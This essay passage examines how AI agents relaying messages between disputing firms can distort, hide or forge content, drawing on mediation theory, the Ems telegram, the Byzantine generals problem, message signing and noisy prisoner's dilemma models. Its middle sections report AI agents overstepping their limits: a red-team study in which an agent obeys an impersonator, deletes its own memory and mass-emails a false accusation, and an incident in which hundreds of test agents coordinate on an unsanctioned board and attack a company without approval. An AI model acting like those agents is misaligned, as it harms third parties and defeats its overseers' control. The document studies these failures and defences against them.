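Neutral mediators face the same difficulty. A mediator that cares only about peace will want each side to make concessions. An easy way to get them is to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, and the mediator would do so even if the other were bluffing. A mediator that shares some of the recipient's goals would also be worse off after an unnecessary concession, so it would tell the recipient if the opponent were likely to back down. The recipient can therefore take its warnings of a fight seriously. Kydd uses this logic to explain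 why Serbia accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo in June 1999, after Russia, which favoured Serbia, had warned of a ground invasion. He acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, and the threat of invasion mattered little.

The argument suggests that an AI relay's instructions affect how far anyone should trust it. A platform that tells its agent to reach a settlement gives the agent a reason to exaggerate each side's determination. If the supplier knows about the instruction, it should discount that agent's warning that the buyer will cancel. It could reasonably give more weight to the same warning from its own agent, which has no reason to frighten it into conceding.

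Bias helps mediators only in some situations. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd studies mediators who try to convince two parties that they can trust each other, and finds that in a single encounter a mediator is ineffective if it is biased toward one side or cares only about cooperation. The mediator needs moderate views of its own on the issue, although wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. An agent that starts each dispute under a new name lacks this incentive because it has no reputation to keep. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add that democracies make more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception.

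### AI mediators and the cost of hiding a red line

The theory assumes a mediator with a well-chosen strategy. Language models have to work out for themselves what to say and when, and some evidence suggests they do this well. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used recorded arguments between people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and received a generic one. A GPT-4 model and human novices each read the arguments and decided when to step in and what to write. Of 106 observers who compared the two without knowing which was which, 71 preferred the model's intervention and 35 the novice's.

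The observers had no stake in the jersey, and the model was compared with beginners. The disputants never saw the model's messages, so the result cannot show whether those messages would have calmed anyone. In a follow-up, human novices mediated 98 live disputes. Those who stepped in at times closer to those a model would have chosen had fewer failed negotiations (11% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Hale and colleagues caution that a model must be placed directly between two human disputants before anyone can say how well models mediate.

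Experiments with simulated disputants have had more mixed results. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, and an AI judge scored how far the parties agreed. Among parties told to compete, the score rose by 6.83 percentage points during talks with no mediator and by 10.65 with a mediator designed to notice social and emotional problems. Among parties told to avoid difficult topics, the score rose less with that mediator (13.25 points) than without one (17.49).

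Models also misjudge when to speak. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to find the turn in a ten-turn cultural dispute at which a mediator should step in. They chose correctly in 11% to 36% of cases, compared with about 17% for guessing, and most of the models favoured early turns regardless of the text. After training on similar dialogues, three small models got more than 90% right. All of these dialogues were synthetic, so the training may not carry over to arguments between real people.

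In all of these tests, the mediator added its own messages to a conversation that both sides could read. None tested a mediator like the couples app's bot, which stands between the parties and decides what each one sees. The studies therefore provide some evidence that AI messages can calm people down, but almost no evidence on whether an AI can safely filter what they tell each other.

Filtering becomes dangerous when it hides a red line, a limit that a party will enforce. Kydd presumes that Argentina would not have started the Falklands crisis if it had known that Britain would fight. If a relay leaves out "we will cancel on Friday" to keep the conversation friendly, the supplier, like Argentina, doesn't know that the other party will act.

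Whether a relay should leave out such threats depends on how often they are real. Suppose the buyer's cancellation would cost the two firms $100,000, and the supplier would prevent it if told about the deadline. Passing on an empty threat would start a quarrel that costs $10,000. If r is the share of threats that are real, hiding them all costs an average of r × $100,000 per threat, and passing them all on costs (1 − r) × $10,000. Hiding them is cheaper only if r is below 1/11, or about 9%. A relay that cannot tell real threats from empty ones would need to be very sure that nearly all of them are empty to justify hiding them.

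The confidential mediator in the lawsuit example avoids this problem because it hides a firm's weakness, which an opponent could exploit, and never asks a strong firm to accept less than it could expect from a lawsuit. It is therefore much safer to conceal a party's willingness to give way than its unwillingness.

A calm conversation is also a poor sign that a mediator has dealt with the red lines. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) inserted AI mediators into hostile Reddit threads and simulated the replies. They report less toxic language but little change in how argumentative the users were. Liu and colleagues found that agreement often fell right after a skilful intervention. They suggest that a good mediator sometimes has to make people state conflicting preferences, which looks like a setback at first. A company that judged its relay by how pleasant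 each exchange sounded would reward it for leaving those conflicts out.

### Relays that profit from a fight

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström examine the case of a third party who wants conflict. Two players each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action without knowing how hostile the other is, and an outside extremist sends a public message. If players who expect hostility want to be hostile in return, a hawkish extremist can push both into a conflict that leaves them worse off. The message works by making each player expect the other to turn hostile, without changing their weapons or interests. A hawkish extremist can't do this if players back down when they expect hostility.

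The best-known case of provocative editing dates from July 1870. A German prince related to King Wilhelm of Prussia had just withdrawn as a candidate for the Spanish throne, a candidacy France had fiercely opposed. On 13 July, the French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, approached the king at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to support it again. Wilhelm refused. Later that day, after receiving confirmation of the prince's withdrawal, he sent an aide to tell Benedetti about it and to add that the king had nothing more to say on the matter. One of the king's officials telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, with permission to publish the news.

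Bismarck shortened the telegram and released it to the press. His version kept the French demand, the king's decision not to see the ambassador again, and the message that he had nothing further to say. It mentioned that the prince had withdrawn, but left out that the king had since received his own confirmation and passed it on to Benedetti, which was why the king considered the subject closed. Without that explanation, the king seemed to be sending the ambassador away rather than ending a finished conversation. German readers saw an insolent demand on their king, and French readers saw an insult to their country. A single public message angered both sides, much as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. France declared war on 19 July.

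Historians doubt that the editing caused the war by itself. The original telegram was already brusque. The French foreign minister had threatened Prussia in parliament a week before the meeting at Ems, and the French government chose to demand a guarantee after it got the withdrawal it wanted. Much of the telegram's fame comes from the memoirs Bismarck wrote two decades later, in which he flattered his own part in events. The shortened text inflamed the public and made it harder for either government to retreat, but the French cabinet went to war even though it also had Benedetti's dispatches, which gave a fuller account of the meeting and described no insult.

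## Messages accepted without checking their source

On 28 November 2008, an impostor claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Unlike the Ems telegram, which did come from the Prussian government even though Bismarck had cut it, this threat had a false source. Gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai after two days of attacks, which India blamed on militants from Pakistan. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day.

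The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which broke the story on 6 December, reported that the president's office had connected the caller without its usual checks. The same man had tried to reach the American Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, but did not get past her department's checks. Rice telephoned the real Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call came from an Indian foreign ministry number, but callers can fake the number a phone displays. A year later, *Dawn* reported that investigators blamed Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then in a Pakistani prison over the killing of the journalist Daniel Pearl.

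### Four questions about one message

A recipient may need to know who sent a message, whether the sender had the authority to send it, whether the words are the sender's own, and whether they are true. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Zardari was deceived about the caller's identity, but even a confirmed call from Mukherjee would not have told him whether India was about to attack. Mukherjee had the authority to deliver a warning but could have been bluffing. The movements of Indian forces would have been better evidence of what India planned.

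The supplier in the invoice dispute has the same problem when the relay delivers the sentence "We are withholding payment on all open invoices." A stranger may have written it, or a purchasing clerk with no authority over payments. The relay may have made a milder sentence harsher. The buyer's finance director may also have written it exactly as delivered and then paid the invoices anyway. The table shows what the supplier could learn from each of four kinds of check.

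| Check | Who sent it? | Did they have the authority? | Are these their words? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Identifies the holder of a key | Only if someone with authority has vouched for that key | Yes, to the letter | No |
| Provenance record | Yes, if each relay signs its entry | Can show who delegated what to whom | Can show where the wording changed | No, but it shows where to look |
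| Call to the origin | Yes, if the recipient chooses the number | Sometimes | Yes, and the origin can explain what it meant | Shows only what the origin is willing to say |
| Independent evidence | Rarely | Rarely | No | Often |

A provenance record lists where a claim came from and who or what relayed it. It is only as reliable as the people and programs that write to it, because a relay that can alter both the message and the record can make the two agree. Calling the origin is the most versatile of these checks, but it fails if the recipient uses a number supplied in the suspicious message. Independent evidence reveals little about the sender, but the recipient doesn't always need to know who that is. If the bank confirms that the buyer's payments are still arriving, the supplier can let its lorry continue while it finds out who wrote the sentence.

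### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, shows exactly how much signed messages help a group reach agreement when some of its members may lie. In the paper's example, an army is camped around an enemy city. A commander sends each of his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell each other what he ordered. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

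"The Byzantine Generals Problem" assumes that every message arrives and that the general who receives it knows who sent it. The only doubtful messages are therefore the relayed ones, in which one lieutenant reports what the commander told him.

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, Anna and Boris, and one of the three is a traitor. If Boris is the traitor, the loyal commander might order both lieutenants to attack, and Boris might tell Anna, "He ordered me to retreat." Anna has to attack, because her commander is loyal.

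Now suppose the traitor is the commander. He orders Anna to attack and Boris to retreat, and Boris truthfully tells Anna, "He ordered me to retreat." Anna has the same two messages as before, so she will attack again, whatever rule she follows. Boris has been ordered to retreat, and Anna tells him she was ordered to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Anna is lying, so he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and no rule can prevent this because neither can tell which of the other two is the traitor.

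Adding a fourth general solves the problem. If one of the three lieutenants is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so a false report from the traitor is in the minority. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants exchange the orders they received, end up with the same list and follow the majority. This takes nine messages, three from the commander and six among the lieutenants. In general, tolerating *m* traitors with unsigned messages requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

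Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. With three generals, Boris can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he cannot forge the commander's signature. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, Anna and Boris show them to each other, see that he is the traitor, and take an action agreed in advance, such as retreating. With enough rounds of exchange, the method works for any number of traitors.

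The invoice dispute also has three parties. A supplier that receives a hostile message through a relay cannot tell whether the buyer is hostile or the relay is faulty, just as Anna cannot tell which of her colleagues is lying. The buyer's signature on the message would settle that. But "The Byzantine Generals Problem" guarantees only that loyal generals will act together as ordered. If a loyal commander misreads his map, they will all follow his order to the wrong city, and a message the buyer has signed can likewise rest on the buyer's own mistake.

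Adding agents also helps less than adding generals does in the Byzantine generals problem, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently gave the same name to a new branch of the code. A falsehood that fools one agent could fool most of them, but a group using unsigned messages can only be sure of reaching agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty.

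### Signing a message that a model will rewrite

To sign a message, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and processes it with a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. If a relay changes "may" to "will", or even corrects a spelling mistake, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

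A language model normally rewrites what it relays, so the buyer's signature would fail verification even if the paraphrase were perfect. The relay could sign the paraphrase with its own key, but that would prove only that the relay wrote it, which the supplier already knew.

The simplest remedy is to send the signed original along with the paraphrase. The supplier's staff can read the short version first and check the original before they freeze anyone's credit. Ordinary software should attach the original, because a model told to pass on the important parts may leave it out.

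The buyer can instead approve the relay's wording and sign that. This is similar to read-back, in which the recipient repeats its understanding to the origin, except that here the relay checks with the buyer. It takes an extra exchange before delivery, and the buyer has to read carefully enough to notice a missing "may". It may be the only option for a confidential mediator. If a mediator keeps the peace by hiding how weak each side is, attaching both sides' original messages could expose those weaknesses.

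The buyer's signature also needs to cover the whole note, so that any cut is detectable. If the buyer signs each sentence separately, a relay can drop the offer to accept a credit note and the remaining sentences will still pass the check. The signed text also needs a date, an addressee and a sequence number. Otherwise, a relay could deliver last year's final notice as if it were new, or withhold a message without leaving a gap visible to the supplier.

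Current standards only partly support checking a message's source. Agent2Agent is an open protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its provider, its skills and how to connect to it. The specification lets the provider sign this card so that others can detect a forged or altered one, but it does not define a signature for the messages the agents then exchange.

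Agent2Agent relies on ordinary web security, in which encryption protects the connection and a login identifies the sender to the receiving agent. That is enough when two agents communicate directly. When a buyer's agent sends a message to a supplier through a mediator, the supplier can verify the mediator, but nothing in the protocol's standard message format shows that the text came from the buyer. The firms would have to agree on their own signatures to verify that.

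### A false name and a false accusation

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had e-mail accounts, long-term memory files and access to the chat service Discord. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how one agent, Ash, dealt with a researcher who pretended to be its owner, Chris.

The researcher first changed the name on their Discord account to "Chris" in a channel where Ash had already refused their requests. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation there and judged the sender's identity by the name and the tone of the messages. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings,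 and the impostor reassigned administrative access to Ash.

Ash could have recognised Chris in any Discord channel if its standing instructions had included his user number. Shapira and colleagues point out that this would not help on another service, where he would have a different number or none.

Natalie Shapira later used the same disguise to test whether Ash would spread an accusation. As "Chris", she told it that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. Ash emailed the warning to its entire contact list and to others. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account there was already suspended.

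Within minutes, several recipients of the warning asked Shapira about it. Checking the sender would not have helped them, because Ash really had written and sent the e-mail. The false identity had been used one step earlier, in the message to Ash, so a signature from Ash would only have made the accusation look more credible. In another test, Ash expelled people from a chat server after a researcher with no authority over the server supplied a list of members banned for alleged offences such as violence.

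Two other agents, Doug and Mira, correctly suspected that a message was a trick, but they checked it in an unreliable way. A researcher had e-mailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over his e-mail and Discord accounts. To check, the agents asked Andy's Discord account, one of the two that the message had said were compromised. The reply was "I am still me, your creator," but an impostor in control of that account would have said the same. Each agent also took the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

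The agents' owner had not lost his account, so they reached the right conclusion, but by a method that would have failed if the warning had been genuine. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain their trust.

These case studies don't show how often such failures happen. Several researchers had tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one succeeded. The agents also ran on OpenClaw, software whose makers advise against exposing an agent to people its owner does not trust. The researchers deliberately disregarded that advice, but a relay between parties in dispute cannot follow it, because its owner will have reason not to trust at least one of them.

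### Approvals that arrive second-hand

An agent can know who sent a message and still be wrong about what that sender may approve. For example, a scheduling agent might tell the supplier's credit agent, "The finance director has approved a freeze on this customer." Even if the message really comes from the scheduling agent, that agent has no authority over credit, so its message is only evidence that the director approved the freeze.

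Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that someone gave approval, not as the approval itself. Delegation down a chain cannot expand anyone's authority. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible.

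OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, reaches a similar result by ranking the sources of instructions. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, although a developer or user can explicitly give them some. A model should therefore treat the line "the director approves" in another program's output as information to weigh. These documents explain how a model should interpret a relayed approval, but they do not give it a way to check with the director.

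During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. In July 2026, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone's approval. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One agent noted this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

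Agents seldom joined only because their peers had. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not check its labels in detail. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about or reach the program that would score them, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrator had helped make them defer to other agents. He also notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case the posts may have given them an excuse more than a motive.

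Anyone could post on the board under any name, and this eventually caused problems for the agents themselves. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they posted 429 signed messages.

These signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nobody outside the group had vouched for the keys, and no signature could give an agent the authority to approve an attack on another company. Not every recipient checked the signatures. One agent considered whether to verify a signature, apparently did not, ran the script and reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. Another posted a high-stakes proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and treated their silence as permission.

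### Four scouts, one of them a liar

A source can lie even when its identity is known. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models cope with this. A model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout gave false reports that mattered to the decision, at a rate the researchers fixed in advance.

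The researchers did not tell the models that a scout might be unreliable. The models could find out because the scouts' areas overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. The researchers compared the models with a simple policy of trusting every scout and with another that excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. One of the four scouts lied, which matches the smallest group in the Byzantine generals problem that can reach agreement despite one traitor.

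On the routing task, accuracy fell as the bad scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 was the most accurate, staying near 85%, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy they could have reached had they known who was lying, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios. Signing the reports would have made no difference, since the models always knew which scout was speaking.

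Making models more suspicious would reduce one kind of error and increase another. A model could protect itself from the lying scout by ignoring every report that no other scout confirmed. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, however, the same rule would discard the decisive facts, because only one agent knew each of them.

Anthropic observes that people do not trust every source equally. Courts discount testimony from witnesses who have something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness from being ignored. Agents seldom have comparable safeguards, because they often have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

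A supplier that distrusts every relayed message equally will ignore a genuine final notice along with the forged sentence about withheld payments. It would do better to decide which messages to check, which doesn't require a general opinion of how honest the relay is. Suppose that wrongly freezing a customer's credit costs $20,000, and that calling the customer costs $20 in staff time and always reveals whether the message is true. The call pays for itself if more than one such message in 1,000 is false. If the message instead changes a delivery time, and acting on a false one would cost only $100 to fix, the call pays for itself only if more than one in five is false.

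### Checking each claim against a record

Agents that exchange thousands of messages a day cannot phone someone to check each one, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how readily agents accept a claim from another agent. Using six popular software frameworks for building multi-agent systems, they gave the first agent in each a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent eventually accepted the notice, even though some of these systems included agents assigned to review the others' work.

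The researchers describe the spread with two numbers. In each round, an agent accepts the claim from a neighbour that holds it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ. For an agent whose only neighbour keeps repeating the claim, the chance *s* of holding it changes from one round to the next according to

s(t+1) = (1 − δ) s(t) + β (1 − s(t)).

The best-fitting values ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for β and from 0 to 0.025 for δ, depending on how the agents were connected. In a chain, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005, so an agent would have a 92% chance of believing its neighbour after one round and a 99% chance after two.

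The formula also supports the point about suspicion. In the long run, *s* settles at β/(β + δ). If a more sceptical agent accepted the claim only 5% of the time but still almost never dropped it, with δ at 0.005, it would take longer to give in but would end up with a 91% chance of holding the claim. Something has to correct the agent or stop the claim from reaching it. (The model assumes that each repetition is a fresh chance to persuade, which may overstate the effect.)

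Deliberate tampering exploits the same trust. In five of the six frameworks, a single disguised falsehood corrupted the final product in more than three-quarters of runs.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agents and records claims and their origins in what they call a lineage graph. The program splits each outgoing message into its smallest checkable statements and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It lets a statement through if it follows from the record. If a statement contradicts the record, the program returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a statement, the program either forwards it labeled as uncertain or looks for evidence first.

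They tested three settings on planted falsehoods in three of the frameworks. The fast setting labels all uncertain statements and forwards them. The balanced setting looks for evidence when a statement comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarises the work of others. The strict setting always looks for evidence. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages and tried AGrail, a guard that judges each message as a whole.

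| Method | Runs free of the falsehood | Runs both free of it and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim record, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

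The guard kept out most falsehoods but rarely left a usable result. Dividing messages into separate claims avoids this, because the program can hold back one bad sentence and let the rest through. The fast setting provides most of the benefit. The strict setting uses more than two and a half times as many tokens and keeps the falsehood out of five more runs in every hundred. Protection was weaker than average in some cases. Against one kind of disguise in the LangGraph framework, the fast setting protected only 58.3% of runs.

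Detecting false claims helped very little unless the program could also block them. When it could check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. That version also used more tokens than any other in the comparison.

A dispute between two firms would be harder to protect in this way. The test tasks involved data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, where correct answers exist, and the program could consult a knowledge base the researchers had built. The supplier can't learn from a knowledge base whether the buyer intends to withhold payment. The program would have to label the forged sentence as uncertain, and somebody would still have to ask the buyer.

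Checking messages against the record can also keep a mistake from being corrected. If the program wrongly confirms that the buyer has stopped paying, later messages have to agree with that statement. When the buyer writes that it never stopped, the program would send the message back for correction because it contradicts the record.

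## How a recipient turns one wrong message into a conflict

If a supplier believes a forged sentence about withheld payments, whether a feud follows depends on what the supplier does next, how the buyer reacts, and whether either firm discovers the forgery. Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round.

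Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any one round, a player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because the other player may punish a defection in a later round. For the buyer and the supplier, a round could be a month. Cooperating would mean paying or delivering on normal terms, and defecting would mean holding back money or parts.

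### One misreported month

The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose both firms follow it but learn of each other's moves only through a relay. In the second month, the buyer cooperates, but the relay reports that it defected. This is a perception error, which means that one party has a false belief about what the other did.

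| Month | Buyer's move | Report to the supplier | Supplier's move | Points (buyer, supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperated | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defected (false) | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperated | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Defected | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperated | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Defected | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

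The supplier defects to punish a defection that never happened, the buyer defects in return, and they alternate from then on. Each averages 2.5 points a month instead of 3. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe the same cycle lasting until the next mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead both firms to defect at the same time.

If mistakes keep coming at a steady rate, cooperation falls to 50% in the long run, however low the rate is. Let c(t) be the chance that a player cooperates in round t, and let e be the chance that the relay reports a move as its opposite. A tit-for-tat player cooperates if the other player cooperated and the report was right, or if the other player defected and the report was wrong:

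c(t+1) = (1 − e) c(t) + e (1 − c(t)).

c stops changing only at one half. A more accurate relay delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With errors in 5% of reports, cooperation falls to 74% after seven rounds, while with errors in 1% it takes 34 rounds to fall to 75%. Eventually all four combinations of moves are equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same average for tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes in their own moves.

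Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Tit-for-tat had recently won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, recovered the 63 programs entered in the second tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They acknowledge that the test is a little unfair because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected noise. The test also differs from a faulty relay, which changes what players hear rather than what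 they do.

The feud is hard to stop partly because most of the reports in it are true. If a relay has a 5% error rate, then once cooperation has settled at 50%, about 95% of the defections it reports are real. Each firm can check its records, confirm that the other did hold back parts or money, and feel justified. But both firms began by cooperating and neither defects unprovoked, so each of those defections traces back to a false report.

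The calculation assumes that the relay turns defection into cooperation as often as it turns cooperation into defection. If it only makes messages more hostile, the second term of the equation disappears and cooperation gradually falls to zero. A relay that sometimes softens a hostile move accidentally helps both firms, because a firm doesn't retaliate for a hostile move it doesn't know about.

### Forgiveness and what it costs

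One remedy is to let some reported defections pass. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after a report of cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after a report of defection. If c is the long-run rate of cooperation, the share of reports that say "cooperated" is r = e + (1 − 2e)c. The player cooperates after all of these and after a share g of the rest, so c = r + g(1 − r). Solving for c gives

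c = (g + e(1 − g)) / (g + 2e(1 − g)).

When g is one third and e is 5%, cooperation is 91.7% and the average payoff is about 2.91. The formula gives 50% cooperation again when g is zero.

Each additional relay makes the report less reliable. If three relays in a row each have a 5% chance of reversing the message, the final report is wrong 13.55% of the time, slightly less than 15% because a second error can undo the first. At that error rate, the same amount of forgiveness yields 82.4% cooperation.

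Forgiveness lowers a player's score against an opponent that always defects. Strict tit-for-tat soon gets 1 point a round, and so does the defector. A player that forgives one defection in three averages only 0.67, and the defector averages 2.33. The defector would still do better by cooperating, which earns 3 points a round.

A subtler cheat cooperates and defects in alternate rounds. Each defection against a cooperating partner gains it 2 points, because it scores 5 instead of 3. The partner forgives the defection with probability g. Otherwise it retaliates in the next round, and the cheat loses 3 points. Without relay errors, the gain equals the expected loss when g is one third, the value that Boerlijst and colleagues use in their version of generous tit-for-tat. If the partner forgives more often than that, the cheat gains more than it loses on average.

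Relay errors lower that limit. They let some real defections go unpunished and bring punishment on some honest players, so a cheat has less to lose. Working through the same comparison with errors shows that alternating stops paying only if

g ≤ 1 − 2/(3 − 5e).

| Relay | Error rate | Cooperation if players forgive a third | Most they can safely forgive | Cooperation at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
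| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| One hop | 5% | 91.7% | 27% | 89.5% |
| Three hops | 13.55% | 82.4% | 14% | 68.7% |
| Five hops | 20.5% | 77.5% | None | – |

A long chain therefore increases both the need for forgiveness and the risk that a partner will exploit it. After five hops, a partner can profit from occasional defection even against a player that never forgives. Molander writes in the abstract that some generosity can repair tit-for-tat without any risk of exploitation, and in this example that holds as long as fewer than one report in five is wrong.

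Players can forgive more when cooperation is worth more. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 points instead of 3, a cheater would gain only 1 point and would lose 4 when the other player retaliated, so with a perfect relay a player could safely forgive three defections in four. The student thesis *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) similarly finds that the most forgiving strategies do best under noise but are easier to exploit, and that raising the incentive to cooperate makes them more stable.

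How well forgiveness works also depends on the other players. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of strategies that evolve under noise, and generous strategies came to dominate. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, this happened only after stricter strategies had created the right conditions and then disappeared. Boerlijst and colleagues agree that generous tit-for-tat fares very poorly among players who always defect. A firm that deals through a marketplace full of opportunists would be unwise to start by forgiving a third of the offenses it hears about.

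### An apology for something nobody did

People often repair a quarrel by admitting fault and accepting some punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat turns this into a rule by giving each player a standing, good or bad. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing without losing its good standing. The strategy is to defect only when one's own standing is good and the other player's is bad.

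Suppose the buyer misses a payment by accident. It knows that it has lost its good standing, so it pays normally the next month and doesn't object when the supplier holds back parts. After that one round of retaliation, both are in good standing and cooperating by the following month.

Suppose the buyer pays and the relay reports that it didn't. The supplier holds back parts, believing this is justified. The buyer knows it has done nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked offence and withholds payment in return. The supplier thinks the original matter is settled, so it treats the missing payment as a new offence. Boerlijst and colleagues trace this exchange and find that contrite players end up in the same alternating feud as ordinary tit-for-tat players, averaging 2.5 points.

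Contrition fails here because the party that would have to apologise doesn't know it appears to have defected. Game theorists call this private monitoring, where each player receives its own signal about the other's move and neither sees the other's signal. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) models a game in which two players who both cooperate may receive two correct signals, two wrong ones, or one of each. If each signal independently fails 5% of the time, exactly one is wrong in 9.5% of rounds, and the players then have different records of who defected first.

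Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare generosity, contrition and a third strategy, Pavlov. They define noise as random errors in implementing a choice, so their comparison applies more to accidents like the missed payment than to faulty relays. In *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, which simulates evolving strategies, errors of perception, the kind a faulty relay causes, did more harm than errors of implementation. Above a certain error rate, the strategies converged on always defecting.

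Pavlov can recover from a misreport. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if their moves differed. After the false report about the buyer, the supplier defects while the buyer cooperates. Their moves differed, so both defect in the following month. Now their moves match, and both go back to cooperating. Neither has to work out who was to blame. The error lowers the buyer's total by 5 points over the two bad months and leaves the supplier's unchanged.

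Pavlov is easy to exploit. A player that always defects alternates between scoring 5 points and 1 point against it, averaging 3, as much as an honest partner earns. The Pavlov player averages half a point. Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more prudent version that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It still recovers from misreports, and it limits a constant defector to an average of 2.33 points, the same as a strategy that forgives one defection in three.

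*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes another strategy, which withstands perception errors only if they are much rarer than slips in action. When two careful firms communicate through a careless relay, perception errors are more common than slips.

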